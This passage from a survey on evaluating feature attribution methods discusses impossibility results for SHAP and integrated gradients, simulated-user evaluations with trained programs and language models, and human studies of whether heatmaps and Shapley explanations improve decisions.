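The pixel version was sound mainly because it rarely gave a wrong answer, though it often failed to give the right one. Using concepts greatly raised completeness, but some of the gain probably comes from CLIP's prior training on a huge collection of captioned images. An ordinary network that saw all the pixels still did better on ImageNet, at 76.0%.

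The precision guarantee is harder to use here because, according to Turan and colleagues, $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data. Measuring precision directly requires the same selected values to recur in many images, which rarely happens with CLIP's finely graded scores. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation and report only completeness and soundness. Even a valid guarantee would take the concept scores as given. If CLIP's score for "mug" partly reflects the kitchen table underneath, Arthur may rely on the table while the explanation includes only the mug.

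## Which questions about a model can an attribution answer?

The tests described so far judge an attribution by the features it reveals, but people also use the scores themselves to answer questions about the model. A refused loan applicant may want to know whether another year in the job would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some of the most widely used methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing on such questions.

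### One score, opposite effects

Their theorem applies to methods that have both additive completeness and a property called linearity. Here the reference output is an average over a set of reference inputs $X$, so additive completeness means that

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb E[f(X)].$$

Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. A model with only one feature leaves nothing to divide, so the two properties together fix every score in an additive model:

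$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb E[f_j(X_j)].$$

This score compares the function's value at the input with its average value at the reference inputs. It doesn't depend on whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

The bank from the first section gave 2 points for each year in the job. Suppose it considers three other ways of turning years into points. The table shows the points under each, and between columns the points change linearly. The applicant has 8 years in the job, and the reference is the average applicant, who has 5.

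| Model | 5 years | 7 years | 8 years | 9 years | Attribution to the job | Effect of a ninth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 14 | 16 | 18 | +6 | +2 |
| Peaked | 10 | 18 | 16 | 14 | +6 | −2 |
| Levelling | 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 | +6 | 0 |
| Dipping | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0 | +2 |

Every additively complete and linear method gives the job +6 in the first three models, although another year would raise the output in one, lower it in another and leave it unchanged in the third. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output. In the dipping model the job gets a score of zero even though another year would add 2 points, so a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output.

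### The question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises as the feature increases near this input, and the alternative that it falls. Someone uses the attribution scores, in any way they like, to set the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it, over all models for which the alternative is true.

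The steady and peaked models have the same attribution, so this person rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $r$ for both. That is correct for the peaked model with probability $r$ and for the steady model with probability $1-r$. Hence

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le (1-r) + r = 1.$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1.

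The theorem extends this argument to any input and any two kinds of behaviour near it, under two conditions. Some of the reference inputs must lie outside the range in question, as the applicant with 5 years lies outside the range from 7 to 9. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave as required inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions exactly. The proof works by tilting the outer pieces until the average over the reference inputs produces any chosen score.

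The theorem describes the worst case, so one pair of models is enough to prove it, but training might rarely produce anything like the peaked model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over simple models such as $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at $x=1$ the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time.

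Their calculation requires the reference inputs to average zero, but the stated result omits this condition. If the reference inputs are −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. With a single reference input at 0.9, the attribution is $0.19a - 0.1$, and the signs differ less than 1% of the time. These scores are therefore much better for questions about small changes when the reference is close to the input.

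The gradient gets all four of the bank's models right, as it is +2, −2, 0 and +2 at eight years. For any one model, it correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. How small depends on the model, however. The output could be flat for a month on either side of eight years and then rise steeply, and the gradient would miss this. (Bilodeau and colleagues state a guarantee for changes of a fixed size, but their proof lets the size vary with the model.)

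### Recourse and spurious features

Two practical tasks require answering questions of this kind. In recourse, someone wants to know how to change an input to get a better result. In the simplest version, they want to know whether raising a feature increases the output more, on average, than lowering it. In the search for spurious features, someone wants to know whether the output responds at all to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the watermark. The theorem rules out any guarantee of doing better than guessing at either task.

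Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues as an example of the risky inference. The analysis took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes features that vary continuously, and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. But the inference can still fail, because a rule that helps in combination with some rules and hurts in combination with others can have a Shapley value of zero.

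To see whether real networks behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output, which gave the correct answers for both tasks. They then predicted those answers from the attributions, using the score itself for recourse and its absolute value for spurious features, and varied the cut-off to trace the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

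SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. This fits the theory, since all three describe the model near the input. No method did much better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so local slopes predict more of their behaviour. The image test also treated single pixels as features, and changing one pixel slightly may barely affect the output, which would make the correct answer hard for any method to predict.

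### Asking the model directly

Running the model with nine years in the job instead of eight is a more direct way to find out what another year would do. One query is enough for each of the bank's four models. An attribution can fail here because it compresses the model's behaviour over a wide range into one number per feature, while the query measures the effect of the extra year.

Finding out whether any change within a range matters takes more queries. Suppose the output responds in a share $q$ of the range. A program that tries $n$ random points and reports an effect only if it sees one will never raise a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability

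$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

A limit on how fast the output can change puts a lower limit on $q$. If the output can't change faster than the input, and it rises by 0.01 somewhere within an input range of 0.05, then it responds in at least a fifth of that range. Eleven queries find such an effect 91% of the time.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features must change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the share can be as small as $0.2^{10}$, and a 90% chance of finding the effect takes about 22 million queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000, but they assume that the region where the output responds isn't in a corner of the range. They also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. An auditor would try the obvious candidates first, such as removing the whole watermark.

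### Outside the theorem

All the usual methods give correct answers about linear models. For richer models, knowing more about the training data or the learning algorithm might make attributions informative, but knowing a limit on how fast the output can change isn't enough. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof covers the common version of SHAP, which draws values for missing features without regard to the known ones. They expect a similar result when the draws depend on the known features, but leave the proof to later work.

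The theorem also doesn't apply to the Connect Four tournament, where each grid entry is 0 or 1. That contest asks which pieces to reveal rather than how the output responds to a small change, so DeepSHAP's success there doesn't conflict with the theorem. (A different result, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns rankings of features for models trained on collinear data.)

### Training a program in the user's place

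The theorem covers one family of questions. For other questions, a researcher could recruit people and test how well they answer with each kind of explanation, but most such studies have the resources to compare only a few methods. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose first screening the methods with a trained program, using a three-step procedure called SimEvals.

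1. The researcher generates many examples of the question. Each contains exactly what a participant would see, such as an input and its attribution, along with the correct answer.
2. A program, usually a small neural network, learns to predict the answers from this material. This corresponds to a practice round in which participants get feedback.
3. The researcher tests the program on new examples. Its accuracy shows how much the material helps with this question.

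The program's accuracy is a practical substitute for the value of information, which assumes an ideal user. If the program learns poorly, its accuracy will underestimate how much information the explanation contains.

Chen and colleagues tested this on three uses. In forward simulation, the user predicts a model's output for a given input. In counterfactual reasoning, the user says whether raising one feature would raise the output. In the data-bug task, the user judges whether a model learned from faulty data. For the last two uses, they also recruited crowd workers, 20 for each kind of explanation. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. The human results for forward simulation come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal.

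The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The program's results are for the largest amount of data. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature, so its own terms serve as the explanation. Anchors explains a prediction with a rule that is usually sufficient for it. The 95% intervals for people extend 5 to 12 points on either side.

| Explanation | Forward simulation: program | People | Counterfactual: program | People | Data bug: program | People |
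|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 70.7 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |
| LIME | 100 | 81.9 | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 99.3 | – | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 98.8 | – | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 | – | – | – | – |

### Why the best method changes with the question

The high scores for forward simulation are less impressive than they look. SHAP has additive completeness, so a program can work out the model's output by learning to add up the scores. The LIME display also included LIME's own estimate of the model's prediction, and when the program was given only the weights, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%. Additive completeness, which did not help the loan applicant, helps a great deal here, but a user who needs the model's output could simply be told what it is.

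For counterfactual reasoning, workers saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and judged whether making it longer would raise the price. In half the cases the price followed

$$30 + (h-h^*)^2 - (l-l^*)^2,$$

and in the other half the two squared terms had opposite signs. The turning points $h^*$ and $l^*$ varied from item to item. Chen and colleagues trained a new model for every item, 10,000 in all. With a single model, the program could have memorised where the price rises and ignored the explanations.

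This task closely resembles the loan example. If the model has learned the formula above and the reference inputs are its training data, the SHAP score for length is

$$\tfrac{25}{3}-(l-l^*)^2.$$

Extra length raises the price of an item one unit shorter than the turning point and lowers the price of an item one unit longer. SHAP gives both items the same score, about 7.3, because it measures their distance from the turning point but not which side they are on. LIME fits a straight line near the item, and the sign of the line's slope shows which side the item is on. The program reached 92.9% with LIME after four training examples. A different type of program, based on decision trees, did no better than chance after 16 examples but reached 99.6% after 64.

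People also did significantly better with LIME than with anything else, but their results varied widely. Chen and colleagues think only some of them worked out how to use the scores. People's accuracy with SHAP was significantly below 50%, but this may not mean that SHAP misled them, because people who saw no explanation in the data-bug task also scored significantly below 50%. In pilot studies, a fuller definition of the scores led many participants to assume that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. The final instructions were less detailed so that participants would learn from the feedback.

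The data-bug task reverses the ranking of SHAP and LIME. The models predicted income from census records. In half of them, the training data gave the average age of 38 to some high earners, as happens when software fills in missing ages with the mean. Each question covered 1,000 people, and workers saw scatter plots of each feature's scores against its values. SHAP and GAM let the program detect the fault every time, and workers did significantly better with either of them than with LIME or the predictions alone. A single attribution was not enough, since the program reached only 63.2% with SHAP when each question covered one person.

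The fault in this experiment was also strong, affecting 30% of high earners. Chen and colleagues chose 30% because it reproduced the plots in an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, although that study reported 10%. At 10%, the program's accuracy with SHAP averaged 82.3% but varied very widely between runs.

In all three uses, when the program did much better with one explanation than another, people also did better with it. This supports using such programs to discard unpromising methods before a study. But people's accuracy was far lower than the program's, and a study with 20 participants per condition can detect only large differences. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into small gaps between programs. A program may also miss information that people could use, because people have background knowledge that the program lacks.

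A high score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. The program trains on the explanations, so it could learn the code from the previous section, in which a corner pixel stands for "cat" or "dog". It would then score 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking faithfulness separately.

### Language models that already know the answer

A program trained from scratch learns only from what the researcher provides. Researchers have begun to use language models as simulated users because these models need no training for the task and can process explanations written in words. Their general knowledge is a problem, though, because it often lets them answer without the explanation.

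Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked four language models to predict what text classifiers would do. The classifiers' tasks included judging film reviews and identifying professions from short biographies. A language model saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's output for 20 new texts that had no explanations.

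Attributions made little difference to accuracy, raising it significantly for only one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and lowering it significantly for another, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also compared ten attribution methods using Qwen. LIME came first, but its average lead over each of the others was at most 0.4 percentage points. None of the 45 pairwise differences was significant, so this test can't rank attribution methods.

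The simulators seem to have classified the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. On one set of film reviews, simulators that saw no examples gave the true label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier on only about half the reviews. Telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

Poché and colleagues could detect this because they chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Suppose instead that researchers use ordinary texts, on which a classifier is right 95% of the time. A simulator that solves the task perfectly and ignores the explanation scores 95%, so it seems to understand the classifier very well, and an explanation can add at most 5 points. If the classifier is wrong on half the texts, the same simulator scores only 50%.

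Including more errors exposes the problem of simulators relying on what they already know, but doesn't remove it. Explanations helped most with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators couldn't rely as much on prior knowledge. The furniture task avoids the problem more thoroughly because each item has its own invented price formula, so general knowledge about furniture doesn't help.

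Another remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn what each one means. Poché and colleagues show that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels stand for. They tested a dummy explanation that names the predicted class, for example "surgeon", but says nothing about how the classifier works. In a comparison of concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of broader ideas instead of input features, the dummy beat the best real method by 2.2 percentage points and no explanation by 13.8. When the simulator could see the class names, the dummy was no better than no explanation. A test with hidden names should therefore include such a dummy, because a real method that can't beat it may only be revealing the names.

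The simulators in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might be better at imitating a classifier's mistakes, but they would also be better at solving the task without help.

### Facts about the text or facts about the model

Attributions can also seem useful because they give the simulator information about the text. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied three language models that answer questions about encyclopedia passages. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The explanation was the part of the passage that a Shapley-based method ranked highest for the first answer.

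Showing the top sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Showing the top word or phrase made almost no difference (−1.1 to +0.6 points). When another language model rewrote the evidence as a fluent explanation, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points.

The prompts Hong and Roth print don't include the passage, so the top sentence may simply supply a fact the simulator needs. In one example, the question is who patented a certain engine in 1805. The top sentence names Arthur Woolf and adds that he invented a related method in 1804, which would help with a follow-up question about that invention. The fluent version leaves out the 1804 invention, and omissions like this might explain why rewriting removed most of the gain.

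Random sentences from the passage can also supply facts. For Llama-3-8B, the model with the largest gain, they raised accuracy by 4.5 points, while the top sentence raised it by 16.9. The choice of sentence clearly matters, but perhaps only because the top sentences contain more of the facts that questions tend to be about. Giving the simulator the full passage, with and without the explanation, would help test this.

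A further control is to show the simulator an explanation from a different model. Hong and Roth did this with step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote themselves. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other models' answers, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama. The same check on the top sentences would show how much an attribution reveals about the model it is supposed to explain.

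The results also depend on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's top sentences fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, and the two simulators made exactly the same prediction only 29% of the time. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately, with enough repeated runs to tell a small effect from noise.

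## Do people decide better with some attributions than with others?

In early experiments, which used photographs, heatmaps did little to help people decide. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to guess someone's age from a photograph with the help of a model's estimate. The estimate made people more accurate, but adding a heatmap made no significant difference, whether the heatmap came from a good model, came from a bad one or was random. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, had people judge whether a classifier had labelled an image correctly. Heatmaps were no more useful than similar images from the training data, and a method's scores on automatic tests poorly predicted how well people did with it.

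People can recognise a dog or estimate an age without any explanation, so a heatmap could add little in these tasks. Later studies used harder decisions, or artificial ones where prior knowledge doesn't help.

### Reviewing cases for risk

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in what replaces a missing feature. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases from five datasets covering card payments, two kinds of loan, personal incomes and risks in pregnancy.

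In every condition, the screen showed the model's risk score. In all but the control condition, it also showed a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the raw data. They decided between "risk" and "no risk", stated their confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. They worked under different conditions in random order, without knowing which version they were seeing.

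The researchers then estimated the effect of each version, adjusting for case difficulty and the participant's experience. The last three columns below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If someone is right 75% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises this to 82%. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to seeing no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

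| What replaces a missing feature | Insertion score | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The mean | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| A uniformly random value | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values taken together from a random case | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Values taken separately from random cases | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values that fit the known features | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
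| Values that would change the prediction | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with a chosen output | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but a useful effect can't be ruled out. The highest estimate was an odds ratio of 1.19, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7. For someone who is right 75% of the time without help, that interval corresponds to being right 71% to 84% of the time with help.

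Confidence rose more clearly than accuracy, especially with the mean, the fitting values and the prediction-changing values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, in which people accept a system's output too readily. They base this warning on the gap between confidence and accuracy, but a more direct test would count how often people followed a wrong risk score with and without an explanation.

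The two versions with the best insertion scores got the worst ratings for clarity. One of them, which replaces missing features with zero, also had the best deletion score. Attributions concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume such attributions are easier to use. But the screen always showed four features, so a more concentrated attribution didn't make the explanation shorter.

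Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the usual automatic measures don't predict how useful an explanation is. They compared those measures with clarity and confidence. Accuracy hardly differed between the versions, so there was no improvement in decisions for a measure to predict. We also shouldn't expect a measure of faithfulness to predict confidence, since an unfaithful explanation can be just as reassuring as a faithful one.

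Some participants may have seen unfaithful attributions, because the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them quickly. For most versions, the network's top feature matched that of a slower, more careful calculation in 80–90% of cases. The match rate was only 63% for the fitting values and 53% for the prediction-changing values, the two versions that raised confidence most.

The professional analysts were no more accurate than the others, but there were only five of them. On every dataset, most participants said they lacked knowledge of the field. An experienced fraud team might use the same charts differently.

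### Marking arousals in a sleep recording

The participants in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) were eight professional sleep scorers. Their job is to mark arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that show up in recordings of brain activity. A neural network suggested where arousals began, and the scorers could accept its suggestions or add their own marks.

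In the black-box conditions, the scorers saw only the network's suggestions. In the transparent conditions, they also saw DeepLIFT attributions for each suggestion, the network's confidence at every moment, its decision threshold and a chart of the signals that mattered most overall. The scorers got the network's help either from the start or only when checking work they had already finished on their own.

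The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 when the marked arousals match the reference labels exactly and falls with each missed or false one.

| Condition | Scorers with help | Network alone | Ratio | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 |
| Checking, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 |
| From the start, black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 |

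Kraft and colleagues report that transparent help was about 30% better than black-box help when scorers used it to check their work. That figure compares the ratios, and about half of it arises because the network did worse on the recording used for transparent checking. Each condition used a recording from a different patient, and all eight scorers got the same recording in a given condition. In plain F1, transparent help was better for checking but worse when given from the start, and differences between the patients could explain either result. The study also can't separate the effect of the attributions from that of the confidence display, so it gives no evidence for DeepLIFT in particular.

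These scores use the clinical labels from the hospital whose data trained the network. On the two recordings that the scorers first marked alone, their average F1 was 0.42 without help and 0.56 with it, while the network alone reached 0.70. But scorers often disagree about what counts as an arousal, and in this study their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Kraft and colleagues therefore also built a consensus from the scorers' unaided marks and the original clinician's. Measured against that consensus, the scorers averaged 0.57 both with and without help, and the network got 0.51. Its suggestions had drawn people towards the labels it was trained on without bringing them closer to their colleagues' shared judgement. (The consensus does favour the unaided scores a little, because it includes them.)

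### Predicting a classification from a heatmap

Real attribution methods differ in faithfulness, but also in how much they highlight and how tidy the result looks, so comparing them can't easily show whether people benefit from greater faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to vary correctness alone.

The 200 participants saw random curves, each with one extra peak or valley added at a random position. An added peak meant class A and an added valley meant class B. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to know which one counted. In one group, the heatmap covered the added feature completely, apart from some noise. In the other three, a sideways shift reduced the overlap to 85%, 70% or 55%.

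Participants had to predict how an AI would classify each curve, though there was no real AI and the class was built into the curve. The position of the highlighted stretch was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the class the way the corner pixels did for cats and dogs. After 20 practice curves with feedback, each person classified 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

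| Overlap with the feature | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

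Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. A steady decline would fit the figures about as well, since accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second. By then it was so close to chance that it had little room to fall further.

Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Participants could also predict accurately without knowing the rule. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 described it correctly, nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern.

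Participants gained almost nothing from a heatmap with 70% overlap, even though it still covered most of the peak or valley and someone who knew it might be slightly off could have looked just beyond its edges. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the shifted ones were merely uninformative or drew attention away from the right place.

The imaginary AI also never made a mistake, so a correct heatmap was correct about both the AI and the curve. With a real model, a faithful attribution may highlight something the model relies on but shouldn't.

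### Picking the right prediction out of four

People tend to accept a prediction when they see it with a single explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) therefore had participants compare several explanations. Each person saw a photograph with heatmaps or other explanations for four unnamed classes and chose the class that seemed correct. Fifty crowd workers took part for each method. A control group without explanations could only have guessed, so the researchers compared the results with the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

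One set of photographs showed bird species, which most people can't tell apart. When the network's top prediction was right, workers chose the correct class 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network to draw a coarse heatmap. The other three methods come with networks designed to be interpretable. Workers chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, which compares parts of the image with stored examples. They did so 45.6% of the time with BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, and 33.8% of the time with ProtoTree, which arranges stored examples in a decision tree. Because the methods explain different networks, some of the difference in workers' accuracy may come from the networks.

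When the network was wrong, workers found the correct class only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues also asked workers which class the network had predicted, and with Grad-CAM they identified its wrong predictions 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they found the correct class. The heatmaps gave workers some idea of what the network had predicted but almost no help in seeing that it was wrong. An attribution is meant to show what led to a prediction, and the evidence behind a wrong prediction can look as good as the evidence behind a correct one.

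In a separate task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on the birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and say that explanations encourage trust. But nobody judged predictions without an explanation, so the workers may have been inclined to agree even without one. Their confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap was centred on the object.

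### Preference and performance

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, asked people which explanation they liked best and also measured what they could do with the explanations, which is much harder. Their method divides an image into shapes of different sizes and estimates a Shapley value for each shape.

Forty-three people took part. For each image, they first saw only the area that one of four methods had ranked highest, and picked the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". All methods revealed the same amount of the image. Participants then saw the whole image with its correct label and the heatmaps from all four methods, and chose the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

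| Method | Named the object correctly | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not reported |

People preferred MorphoSHAP to Grad-CAM by about four to one, yet they named slightly more objects correctly with Grad-CAM. With 976 trials in all, or about 244 per method, the standard error of that difference in accuracy is about 2.6 percentage points, so people were effectively equally accurate with the two methods. A statistical test showed only that the four methods weren't all equally good, and people did best with Grad-CAM. Prabhakaran and colleagues nevertheless say the test shows that MorphoSHAP significantly improved people's ability to identify the object. MorphoSHAP's lead in speed wasn't significant.

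The researchers call the naming task forward simulation, but participants named the object rather than the model's prediction. A method that reveals a dog's face does well on this task even if the network relied on the dog's lead. The preference question has a similar weakness. Participants knew the correct label and were told to look for highlights that covered the relevant pixels without being too broad. A method that outlines whole shapes is likely to meet that standard, whatever the network relied on.

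Other studies also found that people's opinions were a poor guide to their results. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37% of the participants with the least accurate heatmap said they understood how the AI worked, although that group barely beat chance. Among participants with a fully correct heatmap, 59% said so. Self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the group with the fully correct heatmap, and mostly not at all in the other three groups.

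The sleep scorers rated transparent help 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and black-box help 7.4. They rated their trust in transparent help at 8.8, slightly above their confidence in their own manual scoring, at 8.4. One scorer felt that transparent help made the work much faster. It did when the help came from the start, but in the checking phase this scorer took about twice as long with it. Kim and colleagues' participants would give up explanations only for a more accurate model. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than a model with explanations for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

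These preferences matter to a company deciding what to put in a product, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but they don't show which attribution leads to better decisions.

### Quizbowl and chess

Games provide an objective score and players who want to do well. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question one word at a time. The clues start hard and become easier. A player can interrupt at any point, winning 10 points for a correct answer and losing 5 for a wrong one. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected gain from answering is

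$$10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5,$$

so an answer gains points on average once $p$ exceeds one third. Waiting for another clue raises $p$, but an opponent may answer first. Good help should therefore make a player both quicker and better at judging when to answer.

The player's teammate was a program that searched for documents resembling the question. Its screen could show its top guesses with their scores, passages from the most relevant documents, and highlights on the words in the question that matched them. Feng and Boyd-Graber gave players different combinations of these, which let them compare attributions with other kinds of explanation. The players were trivia enthusiasts and crowd workers, who were novices by comparison. With the program's help, the crowd workers answered more aggressively, but they were worse than the enthusiasts at telling good suggestions from misleading ones.

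*Explain Your Move* (Puri et al., 2019) compared attribution methods directly by giving forty chess players puzzles with either no saliency map or a map from one of three methods. The players did best with SARFA, the researchers' own method, which is designed to highlight only the pieces that matter for a particular move rather than for the position in general.

Unlike the player in the Connect Four tournament, these players saw the whole board, so the map could only direct their attention. The map explained a strong chess engine's move, which in a puzzle is normally the solution, so it worked as a hint whether or not the highlighted pieces had influenced the engine's choice.

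### Why people may gain less than a program

BagNet's heatmaps are a clear case of information that people can't use. BagNet computes a heatmap for each class, adds up the values and predicts the class with the highest total. A program could therefore always recover the prediction by adding up the same values. In Kim and colleagues' study, workers had to find the reddest of four heatmaps. On the bird images, they succeeded only about half the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong, because the four heatmaps looked too similar.

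Some people don't connect the display with the data beneath it. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 of the 200 participants described the AI's rule only by the highlighted areas, without mentioning the curve. The highlights showed them where to look but not which class to choose. Practice may help, though 20 rounds of feedback weren't enough for many of the participants who had a perfect heatmap. In the furniture and census tasks from the previous section, people also got far less out of the same attributions than a trained program did.

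Prior knowledge can also help people recognise a bad suggestion, as it did for the trivia enthusiasts. Studies that use artificial curves or unnamed bird species keep participants from solving the task unaided, but they also exclude the knowledge an expert would bring to a real decision.

Reading an explanation also takes time. The sleep scorers' sessions lasted about twice as long with transparent help as with black-box help, partly because the study required them to engage with the explanations. A program doesn't need this extra time. In a busy clinic, an attribution would have to improve the diagnosis by enough to justify the extra minutes, or scorers would have to learn to consult it only for doubtful cases.

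People can also stop checking the model's suggestions. One sleep scorer added nearly every arousal the network suggested. Measured against the consensus labels, this cut the scorer's missed arousals from 20 to 1 but raised the false ones from 156 to 236. In a later black-box session, the same person looked only at the network's suggestions and finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18. The scorer's arousal count was the closest to the clinical count, because the network happened to do well on that recording. If the model is right in most cases, average results can make this reliance look like skill. Studies therefore need to report results separately for cases where the model is wrong, as Kim and colleagues did.

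Finally, many studies are too small to detect the differences that matter when choosing between methods. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, but accuracy varied more between participants than they had assumed. Given that variation, a one-tailed test like theirs would need about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 6.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 3 points, which is larger than the gap between MorphoSHAP and Grad-CAM, would take about 600 per group. Studies need fewer people if each person tries every method, but what people learn from one method can then affect how they do with the next.

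## What should be done when an attribution scores several features alike?

Tied scores are harmless on a saliency map, where tied features get the same colour. They become a problem under a budget, because the masker must either show or hide each feature. When a group of tied features extends across the cut-off, the masker has to select which of them to show on some basis other than their scores.

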